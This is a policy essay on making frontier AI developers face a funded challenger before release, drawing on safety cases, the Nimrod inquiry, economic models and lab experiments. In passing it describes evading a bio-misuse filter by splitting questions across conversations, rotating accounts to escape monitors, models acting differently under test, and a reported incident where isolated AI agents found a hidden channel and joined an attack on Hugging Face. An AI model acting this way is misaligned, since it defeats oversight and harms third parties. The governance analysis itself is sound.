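# Designing regulator-mandated adversarial review of frontier AI systems

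## What contested review is and how it differs from red-teaming and auditing

Contested review is a proposed procedure, modeled on a trial, for deciding whether a powerful AI system is safe enough to release. The company that built the system argues that it is, an appointed opponent argues against that claim, the company must respond, and a third party decides. Existing laws on advanced AI mostly require tests or audits and do not provide for a funded opponent, so the case for contested review rests largely on argument and on experience in other industries.

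The systems at issue are frontier AI systems, a term that *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett et al., 2024) uses for highly capable general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones available. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) counts a system as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best. The worry is that these systems could cause harm on a very large scale, for instance if one helps someone make a biological weapon or if its operators lose control of it.

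The developer is the company that built the system and claims it is safe enough. To support that claim, it can write a safety case, which Buhl and colleagues define as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. A safety case has four parts. The objectives state what "safe enough" means; in one example, the system must have less than a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills a thousand people or more. The arguments break that objective into smaller claims. The evidence, such as test results, supports those claims. The scope states the conditions under which the argument holds, including who has access to the system and which safeguards are running. A list of good practices the developer followed would not qualify as a safety case, because the argument has to reach a conclusion about outcomes.

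Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and aviation, defence and other industries followed. Typically the developer writes the safety case, someone inside or outside the company reviews it, and it then goes to a decision-maker, such as a board or a regulator. Sometimes the regulator both reviews the case and makes the decision.

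Contested review adds a challenger to the middle of that process, a person or team whose job is to argue against the developer's claim. The judge is the official, panel or board that decides between the two. The challenger writes a risk case, which is a structured argument that the developer has not shown the system to be safe enough, or that the system is dangerous. A defeater is a specific doubt that breaks a step in the safety case if nobody answers it.

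### What the developer's argument leaves out

A judge who reads only a safety case can test every step of its argument. If the developer claims that a filter blocks 99% of dangerous requests, the judge can ask how that figure was measured. It is much harder for the judge to notice a hazard that the safety case omits.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, made a version of this complaint about safety cases in general. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she used the term narrowly, to mean an argument for why a system is safe, and she distrusted arguing toward that conclusion. In slides from about the same time, *Cost-Effective Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, she observed that one can always construct an argument for safety, and find evidence for it, whether or not the system is safe. She attributed this to confirmation bias, in which people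 whose goal is to prove a system safe look for evidence that fits and read ambiguous evidence as support. In a mailing-list exchange among safety engineers, Andrew Rae reported Leveson's view that a regulator who receives such a case also adopts the presenters' mindset and stops acting as an adversary.

Leveson proposed certifying systems by starting from the ways they could cause harm, rather than from arguments that they are safe. Her best illustration is a "non-advocate" risk assessment of a new American missile defence system. The assessors looked for ways the system might launch a missile inadvertently, and found so many that deployment and testing stopped for six months. In many of these scenarios, every component was working as intended. The example shows how much a determined search for danger can find in a system already close to deployment. However, it is Leveson's account of her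 own method and has no comparison group, so it cannot show that safety cases do worse.

Other safety engineers accept only part of the critique. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins replied to Leveson and other critics in 2020. They thought some objections rested on false premises, such as the idea that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development, but they found the one about confirmation bias credible. In *The Next Accident Awaits*, the exchange that included Rae, Ladkin (2014) asked why the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs do not suffer from this bias "in spades" if it is such a big problem. His question is fair, but the data to settle it are missing. Buhl and colleagues note that there is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work, although most practitioners believe that they do.

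The best-known safety-case failure involved the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft. On 2 September 2006, one caught fire and exploded over Helmand Province in Afghanistan, killing all fourteen people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in a part of the fuselage that had no automatic fire suppression, a danger the aircraft's safety case had missed. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry that reported in 2009, describes how the Ministry of Defence outsourced the document to the aircraft's original manufacturers for several hundred thousand pounds. The crews and engineers who worked with the aircraft took no part in writing it, and very few knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session, with 40% of the risks, including the fatal one, still open or poorly mitigated.

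Haddon-Cave found the same habits across military safety cases. They were written to show that an aircraft was safe when they should have examined why hazards might make it unsafe, and so became "self-fulfilling prophesies". Auditors tended to look at how a safety case was produced rather than at its substance. He also agreed with Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at York, that the work needs one person who can build the argument and another who can attack its assumptions, and that the second skill is too often missing.

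Haddon-Cave, who ran the Nimrod investigation, lists the safety case as one of seven factors that contributed to the accident, starting with poor design in the 1960s. Leveson's claim that the investigation placed primary responsibility on the use of safety cases goes further than his account. He calls safety cases invaluable when people use them properly, and he wanted to keep them under the name "risk cases" to remind everyone involved that the task was to manage risk, not to assume safety. The armed services and their regulator would write these documents in-house, with a major role for front-line operators. A risk case in this original sense is therefore written by the people responsible for the aircraft, with no opponent taking part.

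### The 2024 proposal

Contested review for AI originated in *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, March 2024). The paper uses the existing name "risk case" for a document written by the side arguing against the developer. Most of the paper is about how developers could argue for safety, and it covers the risk case in only a few paragraphs of its recommendations to regulators and companies. The proposal starts from Leveson and Haddon-Cave's complaints that safety arguments often omit important threats and that assessors may not notice.

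Under their proposal, which they describe as putting AI systems "on trial", the developer submits a safety case as usual, and a competent group of third-party experts writes a risk case. The two sides then go back and forth several times, ideally deliberating in person, and the evaluator (their word for the judge) decides based on both documents.

Clymer and colleagues model the deliberation on the advisory committees of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which meet to discuss medical products. They identify four features that could be copied: the committee is made up of third-party experts, outside organisations and members of the public can often take part, discussion that does not touch sensitive intellectual property goes on the public record, and there is a formal vote. These features describe the forum, but none provides an opponent whose job is to argue against the applicant,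 so Clymer and colleagues add that role themselves.

They also want at least as much expert effort to go into the risk case as into the safety case. To achieve this, regulators "could fund" competent red-teaming organisations and create incentives for other outside experts to join in. The funding is only a suggestion, yet the proposal depends heavily on it. Three people given two weeks to challenge a safety team that has worked on the system for a year would mostly find problems the developer had already chosen to describe.

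The rest of the paper helps show where a funded challenger would be useful. Clymer and colleagues sort safety arguments into four kinds. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting. In a control argument, it claims that the system could not do so given the safeguards around it. In a trustworthiness argument, it claims that the system would behave well even though it could do harm, and in a deference argument, it relies on the judgement of credible AI advisors. Inability and control arguments both depend on the assumption that the people who searched for dangerous uses were roughly as good at finding them as real attackers will be. Clymer and colleagues concede that this is hard to justify, since any such team will miss some strategies. A rival team can search for the strategies that the developer's own testers missed,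 which the developer cannot easily identify itself.

Feakins and colleagues report that the International AI Safety Report, an expert survey of AI risks, directly cited the recommendation. They are unimpressed by it and write that industry authorities such as the Ministry of Defence reviewed risk cases and rejected them, that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases rather than sit beside them, and that the 2024 paper treats the matter only briefly. The ministry's later guidance is consistent with this account. *MASSC Issue 3*, a manual from Britain's Military Aviation Authority, keeps the name "safety case" and explains the pitfalls that Haddon-Cave identified.

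The objection is correct about where the idea came from. But the ministry rejected Haddon-Cave's proposal to give an in-house document a new name and a new discipline. A funded opponent is different, so that decision is little evidence of whether one would help. The complaint about brevity is harder to answer.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) propose something similar in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, but start from a different concern. They expect developers to engage in motivated reasoning when they write safety cases, so they think the writers need "dialectical opponents", people whose goal is to find gaps. They want to correct the writers' bias and raise confidence in the case. Neither this kind of proposal nor a citation in a survey is an example of a regulator running such a review.

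### One filter, four kinds of checking

Developers already submit to several kinds of outside scrutiny, but none of them does the job of a challenger. A hypothetical case shows what each would contribute.

A developer has a model that could help someone grow a dangerous pathogen, so it puts a filter in front of the model. Its testers get past the filter 12 times in 2,000 attempts, a rate of 0.6%. In its safety case, the developer makes a control argument that the filter stops nearly everything, that staff who monitor accounts will catch the rest, and that the system is therefore safe enough to release.

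Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its failures. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), a paper on public red-teaming, describes the main aim of red-teaming as coverage, a complete view of the ways a system can do harm. Many companies have their own red teams, and outsiders can do the work too, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes. In this example, the red team finds another way through the filter, by spreading one dangerous question over several innocent-looking conversations. It tells the developer, whose engineers patch the filter without anyone having to reconsider whether the system is safe enough.

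In an audit, outsiders check whether a developer's claims are accurate and its practices meet a standard. (An independent verification organization, or IVO, is a private body that government licenses to check AI developers.) The auditors confirm that the testers made 2,000 attempts, that 12 is the correct count, that the filter now in use is the one they tested, and that the company followed its own release policy. All of this can be true even if 0.6% is far too high, and a narrow audit will not address that unless some standard sets a limit. Brundage and colleagues want broader audits, in which auditors have deep access to confidential information and choose their own metrics, which would partly solve this problem. They would give the company a structured chance to correct factual errors, and would send the full report to its board, its executives and in some cases regulators. Older industries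 give some reason for caution. Haddon-Cave quotes a former railway inspector who told an earlier inquiry that auditors chased paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate.

In an external review, outsiders examine the argument itself. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes one such review, in which the reviewers listed the defeaters in a Google DeepMind safety case. For the filter, reviewers might point out that twenty testers worked for one month whereas attackers will have years, and that the monitoring step is based on the assumption that each attacker uses a single account. The developer can rewrite its case, publish a reply or do nothing, depending on the terms it agreed to.

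In a contested review, the challenger can use all of this material and must draw a conclusion from it. Suppose that people with bad intentions make 1,000 attempts a day and, at the developer's own rate, six succeed. The developer must answer, and replies that its monitors catch 95% of those before the user has learned anything useful, which leaves 0.3 a day, or about 110 a year. The challenger then produces evidence that attackers who rotate accounts escape the monitors altogether. The dispute is now narrow and quantified, and the judge must approve the release, refuse it, or approve it on a condition, such as allowing only verified researchers to ask the model about biology.

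| | Red-teaming | Audit | External review | Contested review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | The system | The accuracy of claims, and practices measured against a standard | The argument for safety | The conclusion that the system is safe enough |
| Who hears the result | Usually the developer | The developer's leadership, sometimes a regulator; the public may see a summary | The developer, and the public if the reviewers publish | The judge |
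| Must the developer answer? | No | No, though it may correct factual errors | Only if it agreed to | Yes |
| Does a decision turn on it? | Only if the developer lets it | Sometimes, if a regulator, insurer or customer relies on it | Not by itself | Yes |

Real arrangements can combine features from these columns. A regulator can commission an external review and base a licence on it, and Buhl and colleagues describe something similar, with a third-party reviewer between the developer and the decision-maker. Such a review would still differ from contested review in two ways. Its reviewer is free to conclude that the developer is right, whereas the challenger in a contested review has to make the best honest case that the developer is wrong. Contested review also requires the developer to respond to every criticism.

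### "Not proved" and "dangerous"

A challenger can claim that the developer has not shown that the filter works well enough, or make the quite different claim that people will get past it and do serious harm.

Safety engineers already have tools for challenging both a claim and the reasoning behind it. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) recommends marking "undercutting" defeaters on the diagram of the argument. These defeaters attack the link between a piece of evidence and the claim it is meant to support, but leave open whether the claim is true. The paper also suggests building a counter case, which tries to refute the claim.

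In the example, the challenger could argue "not proved" on the grounds that 2,000 attempts by paid testers are weak evidence of what a large number of motivated strangers will manage over a year. Clymer and colleagues give this as an example of distribution shift, a difference between test conditions and conditions of use. The challenger can make this argument without testing the model. To establish "dangerous", the challenger would have to do something like have a person with no training in biology use the released product, and show that they obtain working instructions. Such a demonstration is slow, expensive and itself hazardous.

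A judge who accepts that the developer's testing was too thin cannot conclude from that alone that the filter will fail. A contributor to the safety engineers' mailing list pointed out in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014) that some systems turn out to be acceptably safe even though the arguments for their safety are seriously flawed, so it is often wrong to infer from a bad argument that a system is unsafe.

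The judge may still have good reason to refuse approval. That depends on the burden of proof, the rule that says which side loses if the evidence leaves the question open. Buhl and colleagues place it on the developer, so they assume a system is unsafe until convincing arguments show otherwise. Under that rule, the challenger can win by showing that safety is "not proved". If the burden lay on the challenger, it would have to show that the system is "dangerous", and few challenges would succeed because it is very hard to demonstrate a catastrophe in advance. More testing may resolve a finding of "not proved", while a finding of "dangerous" calls for a better safeguard or no release. A risk case should therefore state, for each of its points, whether it is claiming "not proved" or "dangerous".

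### What the proposal leaves open

Clymer and colleagues ask for a competent group of third-party experts but do not specify who appoints the group, what counts as competence, or how independent of the developer a third party has to be. Many people who know enough to attack a frontier system have presumably worked for, or hope to work for, one of the few companies that build such systems.

Pay is almost as undefined. "At least as much expert effort" doesn't specify a unit, so it could mean hours, salaries or time with the model. The amount of effort also changes a great deal if the months that the developer's staff spent designing tests count as part of the safety case.

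Under the paper's definition, the judge could be a regulatory body or an industry committee. An industry committee would include people whose own systems may be reviewed next. The paper gives 0.1% as an example of an acceptable probability of catastrophe, but its passage on risk cases gives no rule for deciding when the developer estimates 0.01% and the challenger estimates 1%. The passage also doesn't compare contested review with a neutral inquiry, in which one investigator gathers the evidence on both sides and might find the same flaws with less friction.

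The remaining gap is the use of AI in the contest itself. Clymer and colleagues expect that developers will eventually have to rely on deference arguments, in which AI advisors vouch for the safety of other AI systems. They do not discuss whether a challenger may have an AI advocate (an AI system assigned to argue one side of the review), or whether the judge could learn anything from an AI debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a less informed judge. If a safety case may rely on an AI system's assurances, a challenger with only human staff will find it hard to keep up.

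## Deciding whether a contest will do better than a neutral inquiry

A regulator that does not want to rely on the developer's word alone can hire one investigator to gather the evidence on both sides, or it can let the developer argue that the system is safe and pay a challenger to argue that it isn't. Economists have shown that an even-handed investigator can cost more than two partisans, even though a single investigator looks fairer and ought to be cheaper. However, their argument depends on assumptions that frontier AI only partly meets.

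### The price of an even-handed investigator

The argument comes from *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999). *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) restates the model compactly.

Suppose a developer has released an AI system to vetted researchers only. The regulator can open it to the public, withdraw it, or leave things as they are. There may be evidence that the system is safe enough for everybody, evidence that even researchers should not have it, or both. Searching for either kind costs K and produces usable evidence with probability x, which combines the chance that the evidence exists with the chance that a search finds it. If the regulator receives evidence on only one side, it moves in that direction. If it receives evidence on both sides or neither, it changes nothing.

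The regulator cannot see how hard anyone searches for evidence. In this model, it also cannot write a contract that pays for good evidence, because no court could check whether the evidence met the terms. Pay therefore has to depend on the regulator's decision, which anyone can check.

A single investigator earns a reward w if the decision moves in either direction. Someone who has found evidence of danger then has a reason not to look for evidence of safety, since finding it would cancel the discovery and leave the regulator where it started. An investigator who searches both sides has a 2x(1 − x) chance of finding evidence on exactly one of them. For an investigator who searches only one side, the chance of a reward is x. Searching both sides is therefore worthwhile only if

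2x(1 − x)w − 2K ≥ xw − K

which means that w must be at least K/(x(1 − 2x)).

An advocate searches one side and earns a reward only if the decision goes that way. This happens when the advocate finds something and the opponent does not, which has probability x(1 − x), so a reward of K/(x(1 − x)) is enough. (Beniers and colleagues give the advocate's formula, and the single investigator's follows from the same assumptions.)

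If K is $1 million and x is 0.3, a single investigator needs a reward of about $8.3 million and collects it 42% of the time, for an average payment of $3.5 million for $2 million of work. Each advocate needs a reward of about $4.8 million and collects it 21% of the time, for an average of $1 million, so the two together cost $2 million. With a single investigator, the regulator pays the extra $1.5 million to keep the investigator from quitting halfway.

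The saving depends heavily on x. If a search succeeds one time in ten, the single investigator costs $2.25 million, not much more than the two advocates. When x is 0.4, the cost rises to $6 million, and at 0.5 or above, no reward tied to the decision will make one person search both sides. So if evidence of a serious flaw is rare, as one would hope, this argument for a contest is fairly weak.

Advocates can also cost more when the search runs over two rounds, as it does in the model by Beniers and colleagues. If one advocate finds evidence in the first round, the other can no longer win outright and will stop looking unless the regulator also pays for a draw. But an advocate can then earn money from a draw by doing nothing, so the regulator must also raise the reward for winning. Suppose that evidence exists on each side with probability 60%, and that each round of searching finds it half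 the time. Under their formulas, each advocate then receives about $3 million on top of the cost of the work. If one side finishes before the other begins, the regulator can set the second advocate's reward based on what the first has found. This reduces the surplus to about $0.4 million each, but the decision takes longer. Contested review already works roughly this way, because the developer files its safety case before the challenger replies.

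Other economists have relaxed the assumption that an expert's pay must depend on the decision. *Partisan Advocates* allows pay to depend on the information an expert provides, and still finds that partisan experts cost less to hire than impartial ones. *Brave New Data* (2026) studies a buyer who pays experts for proof that a claim is true or proof that it is false. When proof is cheap to obtain, the buyer should reward both kinds equally. As proof becomes more expensive, the buyer should reward only one kind, which sacrifices some accuracy but saves money.

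This affects which experts a regulator should hire. If the regulator pays only for proof of danger, experts who first thought the system safe have a reason to look for evidence that they were wrong. Experts who were already convinced of the danger may add nothing, because the regulator would act the same way whether or not they found proof.

### When the parties can hide what they know

In the version that Beniers and colleagues use, nobody conceals evidence, because the advocates search only for things they would want to show the regulator. A developer may have evidence to hide, since its engineers test a system for many reasons, including to improve it, and learn unwelcome things along the way.

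*When to Request Evidence?* (2026) analyses a party that can run tests nobody asked for and censor the reports. A regulator that fixes its testing rules in advance, whatever the results, gives the party room to do this. The regulator does better if earlier results determine which tests it requests next, or what it decides. Emons and Fluet (2009), in *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony*, go further and allow the parties to misrepresent the evidence, at a cost.

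Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that competition between the parties is sometimes unnecessary to prevent concealment and sometimes insufficient. If a judge knows exactly which tests a competent developer runs, the judge can treat every missing result as a failure, and the developer will then disclose anything better than a failure even without an opponent. A judge who doesn't know which results to expect cannot draw that inference, and adding a second interested party does not generally solve the problem. It can solve it if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, in which case competition reduces the judge's need for expertise and may even remove it.

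A challenger should therefore help a non-expert judge more than an expert one. But the result applies to parties who already have the relevant information, which a challenger may lack.

Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, makes a stronger case for the contest. He finds that an arbitrator who hears two parties does better than one who investigates alone, even if the lone arbitrator is on average as well informed as the parties. The adversarial procedure has the advantage because the arbitrator can place the burden of proof where it will draw out the most information. The 1997 working paper of the same title adds that each improvement in a party's information is worth more than the one before it, which is not true of improvements in an investigating arbitrator's information. If that carries over to AI, a challenger with half the access would provide much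 less than half the benefit.

Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, conclude that neither system is always better. In their model, a neutral investigator reports the average of everything measured, while each opposing party reports only its most favourable result and leaves the court to work from the difference. Suppose repeated tests of a filter scatter around a true failure rate of 0.6%. If the developer runs fifty tests and the challenger runs five, the developer's best result will usually be further from the truth than the challenger's, and a judge who takes the midpoint will lean towards the developer without knowing it.

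### When one side has more to win

Advocates also spend money to win, whether or not the spending informs anyone. The standard model of this waste is the economist Gordon Tullock's, and *Rent-Seeking Through Litigation* (Parisi, 2002) uses it to compare adversarial and inquisitorial systems. In the simplest version, each side's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. If both sides value victory at $10 million, each spends $2.5 million, and each still has an even chance of winning.

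If the developer now values victory at $1 billion and the challenger still values it at $10 million, the developer spends about $9.8 million, the challenger spends just under $100,000, and the developer wins 99% of the time. The calculation ignores the quality of the evidence, so it is too bleak as a prediction. But it does show that the side with less at stake will choose to spend less, even if it could borrow without limit.

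*Incentive provision with multiple tasks and multiple agents* (Kusterer, 2014) includes a model, developed with Achim Wambach and Florian Gössl, in which evidence does matter. Two firms that want to merge look for evidence in favour, a regulator looks for evidence against, and a judge decides. The firms gain far more from a merger than the regulator's officials gain from blocking one. If the difference is large enough, the regulator may not search at all, and the judge then hears only from the firms.

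The proposed remedy is to contest fewer issues. If each possible piece of evidence has an even chance of existing, winning must be worth about 8.7 times the cost of one search for the regulator to match the firms' search across three issues, but only 6.4 times for two. The judge loses whatever the third issue would have revealed. Even so, the decision is at least as good on average as one based on three issues with a silent regulator, provided that each piece of evidence has between roughly a 27% and 73% chance of existing.

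### What happened in the laboratory

In 1972 the psychologists John Thibaut and Allan Lind and the lawyer Laurens Walker studied whether adversarial presentation could counteract a judge's own bias. *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (Lind, Thibaut and Walker, 1973) then tested a common argument for the adversarial system, that partisan lawyers find more facts, on 104 first-year law students.

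The students acted as attorneys in a stabbing case that turned on self-defence. Each could buy facts from the experimenters up to five times, at a price that rose with every purchase, and then chose which facts to pass to the judge. Half of them represented a client and believed that part of their pay depended on the verdict. The other half were told to help the court reach a fair decision, and the verdict did not affect their pay. The experimenters also varied the share of available facts that favoured a student's side (25%, 50% or 75%) and what the students believed about the opposing attorney.

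The partisans bought significantly more facts than the neutral students only when three quarters of the facts were against them, averaging about 26 compared with about 20. Opposing partisans did not give the judge more separate facts, as every combination of attorneys delivered about 18 to 20.

The combinations differed in the balance of what reached the judge:

| Attorneys | Facts found, for and against one side | Facts the judge saw |
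|---|---|---|
| Two neutral attorneys | 50–50 | About 50–50 |
| Two neutral attorneys | 25–75 | About 25–75 |
| Two partisans | 50–50 | About 50–50 |
| Two partisans | 25–75 | About 36–64 |
| A partisan for that side, facing a neutral attorney | 50–50 | 60–40 |
| A partisan for that side, facing a neutral attorney | 75–25 | 88–12 |

When two partisans faced each other, the side with the weaker evidence looked stronger than it was. Lind and colleagues think this effect protects against an unrepresentative first batch of facts, but understates a strong case when the first batch is accurate. In an AI review, the developer assembles the first batch, which is a good reason to want that protection.

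The bottom rows of the table are the most relevant to existing practice, because a developer that submits a safety case to an impartial outside reviewer resembles a partisan attorney facing a neutral one. In the experiment, that pairing consistently tilted the evidence towards the partisan's side, because the partisan passed on almost nothing unfavourable while the neutral attorney passed on a fair sample. A regulator that adds a neutral reviewer to a partisan developer may therefore get a more favourable view of the system than the full evidence supports.

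The samples are small, with five to ten pairs in each arrangement, and the experimenters measured what reached the judge, not whether the judge decided well. The disadvantaged students worked harder, whereas the disadvantaged regulator in the merger model gives up. These results are compatible because the regulator has less to win than its opponent, while the students, despite having bad facts, had as much to win as their opponents and could buy from the same stock at the same prices.

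Kusterer also tested the central idea of *Advocates*, that a person will neglect one task if doing it undoes the reward for another. He and Eva Hoppe ran the experiment with 474 students in Cologne, who played merchants and sales representatives. Each merchant had two products to sell. In one version the products competed, so promoting one raised its chance of selling by 50 percentage points and cut the other's by 30.

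When the products competed, a lone representative promoted both in 36.7% of cases, while pairs of representatives, each with one product, promoted both in 75%. When the products were unrelated, lone representatives promoted both in 87.7% of cases and pairs in 70%. The conflict between the tasks evidently deterred the lone representatives, as the theory predicts.

The predicted saving did not appear. Merchants with competing products paid pairs an average of €8.60 and lone representatives €7.20, and the merchants' own profits were about the same, at €7.20 with pairs and €7.50 with lone representatives. Lone representatives also worked harder than their financial interest required, apparently motivated by a decent fee and some goodwill. Of the 45 who received fairly generous offers under which doing nothing was still the most profitable choice, only six did nothing, and eighteen promoted both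 products.

For a regulator, I would give more weight to the difference in effort than to the merchants' profits, because the harm from a missed hazard could far outweigh any fee.

 Selling products is also only a loose stand-in for searching for evidence.

Management researchers have tested milder forms of contest inside groups, and Charles Schwenk published a meta-analysis of these experiments in 1990. In devil's advocacy, someone attacks a proposed plan. In dialectical inquiry, someone also builds a rival plan on opposite assumptions. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects on face-to-face and computer-mediated group decision making*, describe past research as showing that both techniques improve a group's performance compared with relying on experts without conflict. This supports having a critic, but it is weaker evidence that the critic should be partisan,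 because a good neutral investigator would also question the experts. Critics in such experiments usually argue a position they were assigned, so the choice of challenger depends partly on whether sincere dissenters do better.

Taking a side may also distort people's judgment. *The Adversarial Bias* (2025) suggests that people who play an adversarial role come to see the evidence in ways that suit the role. A challenger may sincerely overrate a defeater, and the developer's staff may just as sincerely dismiss it.

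### Checking the conditions against frontier AI

An opponent adds most where the regulator cannot judge for itself how well someone has searched for evidence. Some evidence about AI systems is easy to check. If someone finds a prompt that gets past a filter, the regulator can rerun it and pay a fixed sum for each one that works. Evidence on one side then no longer cancels the reward for evidence on the other, and in the earlier example a single investigator would cost the same $2 million as two advocates. It is much harder to check whether a reviewer thought seriously about how attackers might rotate accounts, or accepted the developer's assumption after an afternoon's reading. A contest is better suited to disputes that are hard to check in this way, including disputes about what the developer never tested.

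The developer has a strong interest in winning and pays for its own safety case, so the regulator has to fund only the challenger, at an average of $1 million in the example. A neutral reviewer who looked only for flaws in the safety case might cost about the same, but would be doing most of a challenger's job.

Access is a much bigger problem. The developer has the model's internal files, the usage logs, the unpublished test results and the engineers who remember what went wrong. An outsider with the public product can try to get past its filter, but can't know whether the developer ran a worrying test and dropped it. If poor access cut the challenger's chance of finding usable evidence from 30% to 2%, while the developer's stayed at 30%, the regulator would have to promise a prize of about $71 million to make a $1 million search worthwhile for the challenger, and the search would still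 almost always fail. A neutral investigator with legal power to demand records would be a better choice than a challenger with such poor access. Haddon-Cave's inquiry exposed the failings of the Nimrod safety case without an appointed opponent, although by then the aircraft had exploded and nobody could still claim it was safe.

A regulator can correct the imbalance in money more easily than the imbalance in motivation. It cannot make a challenger care about a release as much as the developer does, but it can set a budget in advance, require the challenger to do the work, and limit the dispute to a few issues that the challenger can afford to investigate properly.

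A regulator that can compel access to the developer's records and pay for a capable challenger has good reason to choose a contest, especially if its own staff would not know which tests to ask for. If it can compel access but cannot find or fund a capable challenger, it should run a neutral inquiry. A regulator can also combine the two by having a neutral investigator collect the records, including those of failed and abandoned tests, before both sides argue from them. That would come closer to the conditions in which the law students' contest worked. A regulator with neither access nor money should be wary of holding a contest, because the developer could then advertise that its system had survived a challenge.

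## Fixing what is reviewed, when, and with what legal effect

A regulator that chooses adversarial review must specify which decision the two sides are arguing about, what event starts the review, and what the developer must do if it loses. American and European lawmakers have written many rules about testing frontier systems, but these rules mostly let the developer decide whether to release a system.

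### Which decision to contest

The review could cover training, use inside the company, release to customers, or the renewal of an earlier approval.

Reviewing a system before training could stop a dangerous one from being built, so nobody could steal or misuse it. But there would be no finished system to test, so anything either side claimed about its abilities would be a forecast. The challenger could still attack the developer's security, or its plan for what to do if tests go badly.

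Internal use is easier to overlook. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents through a test of hacking ability that should have kept them isolated. Roughly 1,200 found an unintended way to communicate, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, an AI-development platform. Depp's *Certified Uncertain* takes these figures from an independent report by two research nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research. The main model was an internal research system, so a review tied to public release might never have covered it. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), addresses this gap by counting internal use as deployment. But internal use has no launch date, so a regulator would have to choose one, such as the day a system first works for hours without a person approving its actions.

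A release has a date, and by then there is a finished system with test results to argue over. But delay also hurts the developer most at that point. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biology capabilities, agreed to five business days for OpenAI's Astra model and got four, although the standard SecureBio follows says an evaluation often needs at least 20. An adversarial review would need longer still, because the developer must have time to answer.

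At renewal, the developer has logs of what attackers tried, so the argument depends less on forecasts. But customers rely on the system by then, and a judge will find it harder to withdraw a product than to refuse one.

Release is the best default trigger for review. I would also require review when systems that act with little supervision are put to internal use, and again on a fixed renewal date for every approved system. Training is better left to emergency powers, since an adversarial review without test results would give a judge little to decide on.

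### What starts a review

Most frontier laws identify the developers they cover partly by the computing power used in training. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) gives the threshold as 10^26 operations in California's SB 53 and 10^25 in the EU's AI Act. Regulators can easily check this number, and developers know in advance whether a model will exceed it. But better methods allow smaller training runs to produce equally dangerous models, so computing power is more useful for deciding who is covered than for deciding when to hold an adversarial review.

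A capability threshold tracks the danger more closely. For example, a contest might begin once novices with a model's help complete a difficult step in growing a pathogen more often than a set rate. But the developer usually runs the test and so controls the trigger, and models may behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. The regulator should therefore set the threshold well below the dangerous level and be able to run the test itself.

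Incidents provide firmer evidence, but they come later. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours. Much depends on what counts as an incident. Khan (2026) notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that four years after Congress passed a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks, there was still no settled definition of a reportable attack. ARI would also let a whistleblower's disclosure prompt an examination, which helps when a developer would rather not disclose an incident.

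Changing an existing system significantly can be as risky as releasing a new system. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that would regulate frontier developers nationally, defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a model is deployed that makes a new catastrophic risk assessment necessary. Its examples include publishing the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and letting customers fine-tune it. The definition is somewhat circular, because someone must decide whether a new assessment is necessary before they can classify the change. The bill would require a new Under Secretary of Commerce to write criteria within 180 days.

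Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026), a set of proposals for governments, offers a more usable test. A developer would have to publish new safety documentation for a model that is materially more capable in a covered risk area than any it has deployed before, or that has materially weaker safeguards than an earlier model of comparable or greater capability. The second condition covers a developer that removes a model's filter without changing the model itself. If incidents were added, this test would be a reasonable trigger for a contest.

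### What the ruling does

A purely advisory review is the easiest to set up, since the regulator needs no power to compel anyone and the developer has less reason to fight it. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 takes roughly this approach. According to Depp, developers may give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them, and the order disclaims any authority to require a licence.

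The same administration then ordered an AI company to restrict access to one of its models, which Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* describes as a first. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (2026) found it hard to see a coherent strategy behind the government's interventions, and ARI says that officials now regularly prevent releases on unspecified criteria. A government can evidently block models without a formal system for doing so, but a contest would at least require it to state its reasons and hear a response.

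A ruling with published reasons puts more pressure on the developer. OpenAI's blueprint for federal law, which Khan reproduces with commentary, would require the most capable models to undergo evaluation by CAISI, the federal AI testing centre, before public release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but not approve or block a release. The developer would have to publish the findings and explain how it responded. A challenger could be useful under such a rule because the developer would have to answer the risk case in public. The scheme depends on the evaluator being free to publish, but according to the Center for AI Safety, officials reportedly told CAISI in June to stop making its evaluations public.

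The blueprint also lets a developer release its model without penalty if CAISI misses the deadline. Khan objects that developers would then be most likely to escape the requirement when the agency is most overloaded, and suggests a time-limited extension instead. The problem would be worse in a contest, where a developer could use up the challenger's time by handing over documents late. The review period should therefore pause while the developer has yet to provide anything it owes the challenger.

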